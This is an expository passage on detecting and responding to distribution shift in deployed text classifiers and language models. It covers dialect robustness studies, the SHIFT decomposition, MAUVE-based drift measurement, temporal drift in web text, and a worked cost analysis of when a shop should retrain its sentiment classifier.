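Embedding-based metrics are based on the assumption that texts are riskier when their vectors lie further from those of familiar text. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested a similar assumption with ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems. Lin, Mao and colleagues built ReDial for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) by hiring speakers of African American English to rewrite problems in coding, logic, mathematics and planning. Other people then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information.

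Yang compared these rewrites with translations and with character noise, such as deleted letters and random capitals. She measured the cosine similarity between each version's hidden states and those of the original. Hidden states are the vectors a model computes at each layer, and contextual embeddings come from them. At the final layer, the African American English versions were the closest to the originals, but accuracy on them fell by 3.09 points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for noise and translation.

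A drift metric based on these distances would rank the changes incorrectly, giving a stronger warning for random capitals than for a dialect that lowers accuracy several times as much. Noise may move the vectors a long way in directions that don't affect the answer, while dialect moves them a short way in directions that do. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these directions because it combines them all into one number.

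The result shows that a small distance in a model's hidden states doesn't guarantee that the model will stay accurate, though it covers only one dialect and a few other changes, in general-purpose models. It is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that embedding distance after fine-tuning is good at identifying a classifier's individual errors, because fine-tuning adapts the vectors to the task.

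Other measures of difference were no better at predicting accuracy loss. Perplexity, the exponential of a language model's cross-entropy, rose by a factor of 1.65 for African American English and 2.06 when Yang deleted 15 per cent of characters, but the deletions reduced accuracy less. In Pan and colleagues' data, the order of the dialects by perplexity roughly matched their order by accuracy loss on BoolQ, but perplexity didn't indicate how large the loss would be. Singaporean English multiplied perplexity by about 25 on SciQ and 13 on BoolQ, yet the models lost more accuracy on BoolQ.

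### Testing whether the tokenizer is to blame

A tokenizer splits text into the units that a language model processes, usually words or pieces of words. For example, it may keep "building" as one unit but split "buildin'" into three. Tokenizers split African American English into slightly more units per word, so they are an obvious possible cause of the errors.

Yang tested this by feeding nine models text in both dialects one character at a time, without changing their parameters. If the usual splitting were the sole cause, the accuracy gap between dialects should have closed. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could still identify the dialect from a model's hidden states with at least 86 per cent accuracy.

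The test removes the usual splitting only when the model is in use. All nine models were trained on text split the usual way, so the tokenizer could still have contributed to the gap during training. But changing how a trained model splits its input is unlikely to solve the problem.

### How far rule-generated dialect stands for real speech

Grammar rules make it easy to rewrite thousands of questions, but they capture only part of a dialect. Lin and colleagues applied such rules to the standard versions of their problems and found that accuracy fell further as they added more dialect features. Even the heaviest use of the rules lowered accuracy less than rewrites by human speakers did. Typing errors also lowered accuracy less than the human rewrites, at least in the larger models, even when enough errors were added to make the text equally hard for the model to predict.

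Much of the difference is in wording that the rules don't change. One speaker rephrased an instruction to "encode" an answer as "wrap it up", which no rule about verbs or negation would produce. GPT-4o sometimes misread "you gon' write a python function" as a general statement instead of an instruction. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest that their results may underestimate the harm to real speakers.

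Rules can also exaggerate a dialect by using its features too often. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) searched 100 five-turn extracts from interviews with speakers for five well-known grammatical features, including habitual "be" and the missing "to be". They found none of these features in 37 extracts, and habitual "be" in only 14 of the 500 turns. By contrast, Multi-VALUE changed 97 per cent of BoolQ questions when it rewrote them as African American English. It has many more than five rules, but it also uses uncommon features more often than speakers do, as a stress test.

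These two faults bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the loss measured on a rule-generated dialect can be higher or lower than the loss for real users. Rules are better suited to finding which constructions a model handles badly. Estimating the total loss requires text from speakers of the dialect, preferably written for the same purpose as the text the deployed model receives.

*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) gives some support for using synthetic text. In German, Italian and Arabic, artificial changes affected tokenization in broadly the same way as real dialect. But Yang found that tokenization alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, so synthetic text that is tokenized like real dialect may not produce the same errors.

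### Separating a change in the texts from a change in the labels

Controlled rewriting cannot detect concept shift, because it keeps the correct answer fixed. It also shows what a model is sensitive to without showing what went wrong in deployment. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with SHIFT, a set of statistical tests that use real source and target data.

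Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error on text x under the source's labels, and Z₁(x) its expected error under the target's labels. E₀ and E₁ are averages over source and target texts. The total rise in error then splits into two parts:

E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in brackets comes from covariate shift, since only the texts change. The rest comes from concept shift, which Singh and colleagues call outcome shift.

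Suppose the share of laptop reviews that mention batteries rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The classifier's error on these reviews rises from 10 to 30 per cent because customers now expect more, while its error on other reviews stays at 5 per cent. Total error rises from 6 to 15 per cent. With the new mix of reviews but the old error rates, it would have been 7 per cent. Covariate shift therefore accounts for one percentage point of the rise and concept shift for eight, so the shop needs to label recent battery reviews and can't rely on adding more old ones.

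SHIFT looks for such effects in subgroups, because a small average fall in accuracy can hide a large fall in one subgroup. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum fall that matter. SHIFT uses half of the data to find a candidate subgroup for each kind of shift, and the other half to test whether the fall there exceeds the chosen minimum. Testing on separate data makes it less likely that a chance pattern is mistaken for a real one.

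Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The source was comments that don't mention women, and the target was comments that do. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the target, but SHIFT gave strong evidence (p = 0.00 after rounding) that covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in a subgroup making up at least 5 per cent of comments. There was no evidence of a comparable effect from concept shift (p = 0.83), though that doesn't prove that the labels meant the same thing in both sets.

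To interpret the subgroup, Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o to help review its comments. Comments in the target data more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. This suggests that the topic changed, but the review only describes the affected comments and doesn't test what caused the errors. A team could follow up by rewriting some of the comments.

SHIFT can also test whether particular variables explain a fall in performance, if the data include interpretable variables. For a model that predicts hospital readmissions, it flagged the number of emergency visits. The two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently, and after a correction the covariate effect was no longer significant. To use this test on text, someone would first have to supply suitable variables, such as counts of grammatical features.

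The main practical obstacle is the need for labels. The covariate part requires labels only from the source, but the concept part also requires them from the target. The hospital and insurance datasets in the study had about 3,000 to 12,000 examples in both the source and the target, whereas a few hundred labels are enough to detect a large overall fall in accuracy.

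## Monitoring deployed models over time and deciding when an alarm matters

A deployed classifier receives new text every day, so the team that runs it has to keep comparing that text with older text and deciding whether a change needs a response.

### Choosing a reference, a window, a metric and a threshold

Monitoring by drift takes five steps:

1. Choose a reference sample of texts on which the team has measured the model's accuracy.
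2. Divide the incoming text into windows, such as one week or 500 texts.
3. Calculate a drift metric between each window and the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the metric passes a threshold.
5. After an alarm, decide whether to ignore it, label some of the new texts or retrain the model.

The reference texts should be ones the model did not train on. Training texts contain no words that are new to the training data, so their vocabulary drift is artificially low, and every later window would look unusual by comparison.

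Fixed and moving references detect different changes. A shop that uses a moving reference, comparing each month with the one before, will notice a sudden change but may miss a slow one. An accuracy loss of 0.3 points a month adds up to 3.6 points in a year, though no single month looks alarming. A fixed reference reveals slow change, but it may also cause an alarm every December, when customers write about gifts. The shop could use both references and also compare each December with the previous one.

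Short windows give noisy results, while long ones dilute a recent change. For example, if guitar reviews start to arrive on a Monday and make up 20 per cent of all reviews from then on, they will be 20 per cent of a one-week window ending that Sunday, but only 5 per cent of a four-week window ending the same day.

A two-sample test is a poor way to set the threshold, because with thousands of texts per window it detects differences too small to matter. The shop can instead calculate the metric for past windows in which accuracy held steady, and set the threshold above 95 per cent of those values. One harmless window in 20 will still cause an alarm, or 2.6 false alarms a year with weekly windows and 18 with daily ones. If the shop monitors three independent metrics, the weekly chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent, which is about seven weeks a year.

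### Finding a reference for a general-purpose language model

A team that uses a general-purpose language model can rarely learn much by comparing new text with the model's training data. Developers of commercial models seldom publish the data. Where the data are public, they can run to trillions of words on almost every subject, so hardly any word in a new text would be missing from them.

The team can instead use as its reference the prompts on which it last measured the quality of the model's answers. If it fine-tuned the model on its own examples, it can also use the prompts from those examples, as Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Their framework, LENS, measures how far later prompts differ from the fine-tuning prompts and how much worse the model's answers are as a result.

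The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. From about 479,000 English prompts and their answers, Seegmiller and Preum built 192 pairs of training and test sets:

- In 64 pairs, the test prompts are later than the training prompts. The researchers sorted the collection by date and cut it into 12 equal parts, which they call months.
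- In 56 pairs, the prompts come from different groups of users. The eight groups depend on how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- In 72 pairs, the prompts come from different places. There are nine, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, for 81 models in total. For each pair, they compared the model trained on the original prompts with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or whether they tied. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the first model lost.

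Like the target drop, the loss rate compares a model with an oracle trained on the target. But the loss rate measures only how often the model does worse, not by how much. A model whose answers are always slightly worse than the oracle's has a loss rate of 100 per cent.

### How MAUVE measures drift

The main drift measure in LENS is MAUVE, which other researchers designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. It works as follows:

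1. Compute an embedding of every prompt in both sets.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters, and calculate the share of each set that falls in each cluster. This gives two distributions, P and Q.
3. Form mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
4. For each mixture, plot a point with the coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a constant, usually 5, and the divergences use natural logarithms.
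5. Take the area under the resulting curve.

The area is 1 if the two distributions are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap, so a lower score means more drift. The scale is far from linear. Suppose a share s of each set falls in clusters that both sets use equally, and the rest falls in clusters that only one set uses. KL(P‖R) is then (1 − s)·ln(1/λ), and the area works out as follows:

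| Share of prompts in common clusters | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.05 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that only a fifth of the prompts are of a new kind.

LENS uses three other measures. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no drift. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words the two sets share. Perplexity measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts the test prompts.

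### Whether the measures predicted the losses

The averages over the three models were:

| Change | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

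The study's headline 73 per cent average loss is the mean of the three loss rates, not a 73 per cent drop in performance. The loss from changes over time was modest. Excluding ties, the model trained on older prompts lost about 54 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected if two models were equally good.

Drift and the loss rate both tended to rise with the lag between the training and test months. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53 per cent of comparisons and won 30 per cent. The correlation between drift and the loss rate is weak evidence for MAUVE, because anything else that grows with time would also correlate with the loss rate. A team could get a similar warning by counting the months since it last trained the model.

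MAUVE was a poor guide to the loss rate across the three kinds of change. It showed more drift over time than between user groups, yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. The oracle for month 7 was trained on months 0 to 7, so about half of its prompts came from the same months as the other model's, while models for different user groups had no such overlap.

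Comparing places with user groups is fairer, because in both cases the oracle learned only from the target. When the model trained on prompts from Tokyo was tested on prompts from California, MAUVE was 0.54 and the loss rate was 77 per cent. User groups drifted less on average, with a MAUVE of 0.61, but their loss rate was higher, at 87 per cent. A threshold that suits one kind of change may therefore be wrong for another.

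The losses between user groups are surprisingly large for models that differ only in 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Repetition may be one reason. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts but found that heavy users often send variations on one template. If the oracle trained on near-copies of the test prompts, it had an advantage it would not normally have with a new group of customers.

The measured drift also depended on the model that supplied the embeddings. For changes over time, the average Δ-score was 0.496 with Llama 3 8B, almost the same as for random samples, but 0.405 with Qwen2.5 14B. The two models' loss rates were nearly equal, at 44 and 45 per cent.

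Perplexity barely changed, and it was slightly lower for prompts from another user group than for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard to predict. A general-purpose model can therefore predict the wording of a prompt well and still answer it worse than a model trained on similar prompts.

### How web text changes from year to year

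Web pages used to train language models provide longer records of drift. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied three large collections that start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. The typical document became longer and easier to compress over time. The mix of parts of speech, the mix of subjects and the average embedding moved steadily away from their 2013 values. In one collection, the average embedding moved about as far as two different collections were from each other in 2013.

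Some of this drift comes from changes in how the text is collected, not in how people write. The mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that gathers the pages, began to include many more websites. The number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A shop that starts importing reviews from another website can have the same problem, so the first thing to check after an alarm is whether the way text is collected has changed.

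To find out whether the drift matters, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection and tested it on the other years. Their measure is the excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Like the target drop, the excess loss accounts for how difficult the test data is. It grew with the number of years between training and test.

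It was also larger when the model moved from earlier to later text, as deployed models always do, than in the opposite direction. A likely reason is that later text still refers to earlier people and events, whereas text from 2013 can't mention a product from 2020. Old pages also stay online, so a later collection can include them. A symmetric metric such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't reflect the difference between the two directions.

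### Recent scores as forecasts

Thomas and colleagues also tested how well past scores predict future ones, using 19 open models and 12 datasets with dated examples. They compared the average of all past scores with the most recent score alone and with Chronos-2, a model that forecasts time series. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Forecast | Next year | Next month | Next month, coding benchmark |
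|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The last column comes from a separate test on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Using the most recent score as the forecast is the no-drop baseline with a recent source, and it cut the error in the yearly forecasts by about a third. A team should therefore prefer recent labelled texts as its reference and replace them as they age.

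Old scores can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. In a test on classifying scientific papers, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average of all past scores in each of 11 years, although Qwen3 32B was the best model in 10 of them. The average still included many years from before Qwen overtook Llama.

The scores did not always fall with time. On newer examples, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did worse at matching citations to scientific papers but better at answering questions about the news.

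### Older evidence that time can pass without harm

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, had already separated two questions about time. One is whether a model's score falls as its test data become newer. The other is whether a model trained on more recent data would score higher. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three-year periods of Amazon reviews and New York Times articles and measured F1:

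| Task | Old model, next period | Old model, last period | Recently trained model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of the newspaper | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The sentiment model, trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003, scored 4 points higher on reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on those from 2004 to 2006. A model trained on reviews from 2013 to 2015 scored 5 points higher still. This is the unobserved challenge, in which a model's score rises and the team doesn't notice that a model trained on newer data would do better. Time also did little visible harm in Chang and colleagues' work, where the average loss on later Amazon reviews was small.

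On the newspaper task, the old model lost 6 points and a recurrent network with no pretraining lost 11.7, so pretraining seems to reduce the loss over time. RoBERTa's pretraining text covers some of the same years as the test, which could have helped it. But an older system whose pretraining text ended before 2016 also improved on the latest Amazon reviews, so this overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

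### Separating vocabulary from the mix of labels

A change over time can combine new words with a new mix of labels. In *TARDIS*, Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) separated the two using small T5 language models, each fine-tuned on text from one period. The models identified the conference that published an AI paper, the political party of a tweet's author, and the publisher of a news article.

To isolate vocabulary change, the researchers resampled the later test texts so that each label was as common as in the training period. To isolate label shift, they removed more and more examples of one label from test texts dating from the training period.

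TARDIS corrects for time without retraining the model. It subtracts the model's average hidden state on training-period texts from its average on later texts, multiplies the difference by a number α, and adds the result to the hidden state of each new text. A positive α moves the hidden state towards the later period, and a negative α moves it back towards the training period.

Positive values raised accuracy under label shift, and negative values could raise it under vocabulary change. This makes sense if the average hidden state reflects the mix of labels. If Republican tweets become more common, the average moves towards their hidden states, and adding the difference makes the model choose "Republican" more often. New vocabulary needs the opposite correction because it moves the hidden states away from the region where the model learned to tell the labels apart.

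On the original data, positive values worked best for conferences and political parties, where the mix of labels had changed a lot. A negative value worked best for news publishers, where the mix was constant. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 points for conferences, 2.3 for political parties and 0.5 for news publishers. The news result did not carry over to GPT-2, another small model.

Resampling controls only for the mix of labels. Grammar, topics and the correct label for a given text may all have changed along with the vocabulary, so the test can separate label shift from other changes but can't show which of those changes occurred.

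A shop can investigate an alarm by comparing the reviews that its classifier now labels positive with those it labelled positive in the reference data, and doing the same for negative reviews. If the reviews as a whole have drifted but neither group has, the likely cause is a change in the proportion of happy and unhappy customers.

### A change of language that did no harm

The clearest case of a large change with no loss comes from an audit of typed decision models. These models receive a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer. A company can automatically accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. Selective accuracy is accuracy on the accepted answers.

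Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested a multilingual model on streams of 9,000 requests, with one change partway through each stream. The model had to identify what the user wanted. Selective accuracy changed as follows when the model stayed the same:

| Change in the stream | Change in selective accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Requests switch from Portuguese to English | +0.1 |
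| New topics appear | −6.0 |
| Two pairs of labels swap meanings | −9.5 |

A metric based on word frequencies would give its strongest warning for the first change, because Portuguese and English share few words. It would give no warning for the last change, because only the correct labels changed. Ranking the three changes by this metric would put the least harmful first and the most harmful last.

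A change of language can make a model miss its accuracy target. In another part of the audit, Brom and Li chose a confidence threshold in English for a different model, so that at least 95 per cent of accepted answers would be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. In English, 96.2 per cent of accepted answers were right, 1.2 points above the target. The 8 versions that met the target lost at most 1.1 points, and the rest lost at least 1.2. The loss a team can tolerate therefore depends on how far above its target the model starts.

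In a further test on news headlines from 2012 to 2022, Brom and Li counted a change from one year to the next as harmful only if the unchanged model lost at least 2 points of accuracy. This rule excludes years in which the headlines changed but accuracy fell by less than that. It requires labels, and the right cut-off depends on the use. A 1.5-point loss would not count, although it would have missed the 95 per cent target above.

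Small audits make it hard to apply such a rule quickly. In the 9,000-request streams, each window had 500 requests, and people checked a random 5 per cent of the accepted answers, or about 25 per window. With 25 answers at 95 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 4.4 points, so one window can't reliably reveal a 6-point fall. An automatic system that waited for strong evidence from these checks typically didn't retrain until 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 after labels swapped.

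### Why reacting to every alarm can lower accuracy

Retraining after an alarm can replace a good model with a worse one. Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 reviews is 90 per cent accurate. After an alarm, the shop has time to label only 1,000 recent reviews, and a classifier trained on those alone is 87 per cent accurate. A harmful change would lower the old classifier's accuracy to 80 per cent, but only one alarm in ten signals such a change. Average accuracy after an alarm then depends on the policy:

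| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always retrain | 87% |
| Never retrain | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89% |
| Retrain only after harmful changes | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 87 = 89.7% |

Retraining loses 3 points after a false alarm and gains 7 after a harmful change. Retraining after every alarm is therefore better than never retraining only if more than 30 per cent of alarms signal harmful changes. The shop could reduce the loss from false alarms by training on the old and new reviews together.

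Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, give an example from real flight records rather than text. A standard detector raised 36 alarms, each triggering an update, and the model's average accuracy was 48.64 per cent. With a self-adjusting threshold, the detector raised 3 alarms and accuracy was 58.31 per cent.

The method tests each alarm by running three versions of the model side by side on the next batches of labelled data. One version adapts to the data from just before the alarm, one adapts to the current data, and one ignores the alarm. The method raises the alarm threshold if the version that ignored the alarm does best, and lowers it if the version adapted to the data from just before the alarm does best.

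With another detector on the same flight records, however, accuracy fell from 55.62 to 52.17 per cent in a setting where the model learned only after alarms. Lu and colleagues also prove that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of updating, and that even a detector with no false alarms and no delay may not give the highest accuracy. Such a detector would also detect slight changes, and updating the model for those can make it forget useful knowledge.

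Similarly, after the language switch in Brom and Li's audit, the unchanged model missed its 95 per cent target in 3 per cent of the windows, while a system that retrained every 3,000 requests missed it in 26 per cent.

Retraining did help when the change was harmful, but choosing a new confidence threshold in every window helped more. After new topics appeared, the unchanged model missed the target in 94 per cent of windows, the regularly retrained model in 83 per cent, and the model whose threshold was reset in 37 per cent. Resetting the threshold sent more requests to people, so it suits a company that can afford more human review.

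Other studies have found that frequent rebuilding raises accuracy. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, used artificial streams of numerical data and a detector that raised alarms at random. Streams with more frequent false alarms tended to have higher accuracy. The findings probably differ because the classifiers had different amounts of training to lose. These classifiers started with only 200 examples and received data in batches of 200, so a rebuilt classifier could learn from about as much data as the one it replaced. Rebuilding a classifier trained on 50,000 reviews would discard much more training.

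### A worked decision

In this invented example, a shop's sentiment classifier is 90 per cent accurate on held-out reviews and processes 5,000 reviews a week. Each wrong label costs the shop £1, so each point of lost accuracy costs £50 a week. The next scheduled retraining is 13 weeks away, and retraining now would cost an extra £1,300. Losing one point for 13 weeks costs £650, so early retraining saves money only if it recovers more than 2 points.

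In the past six months, the weekly average vocabulary drift has stayed between 6.1 and 6.3 nats, and the shop has set its threshold at 6.35. This week the average is 6.8. The shop first checks that it is still collecting reviews in the same way. It then lists the words that contributed most to the rise and finds "fret", "strings" and "pickups". The shop has started selling guitars, and 30 per cent of the week's reviews are about them.

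The shop labels a random sample of 400 reviews from the week, at 25p each:

| Reviews | Sample | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitars | 120 | 106 | 88.3% |
| Other products | 280 | 250 | 89.3% |
| All | 400 | 356 | 89.0% |

The estimated loss is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.6, so the true loss could still exceed 2 points. The shop considers labelling another 1,200 reviews for £300. If the true loss is normally distributed with that mean and standard error, it exceeds 2 points by an average of 0.25 points, counting the excess as zero when the loss is below 2. Ignoring the alarm therefore has an expected cost of 0.25 × £650, or about £160. Perfect information could not save more than that, so the extra labels aren't worth buying. The shop leaves the classifier alone and adds guitar reviews to its reference so they don't cause the same alarm every week.

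It also labels 100 random reviews every week, whether or not there is an alarm. Some months later, drift is within its normal range, but the model gets only 336 of the last 400 labelled reviews right. Accuracy is 84 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 80.4 to 87.6, so the loss is almost certainly more than 2 points. Many of the mistakes are on reviews like "The battery lasts six hours", which customers now mean as a complaint.

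The next scheduled retraining is again 13 weeks away. A 6-point loss would cost £3,900 by then, so spending £1,300 to retrain early is worthwhile if it recovers at least a third of the loss. The shop labels recent battery reviews, adds them to the old training data and trains a new classifier. Before switching, it tests both classifiers on 800 recent reviews that neither has seen. Only the new classifier is right on 72 of them, and only the old one is right on 40, so the new one is 4 points more accurate. The gain is significant by McNemar's test (statistic 9.1), so the shop deploys the new classifier.
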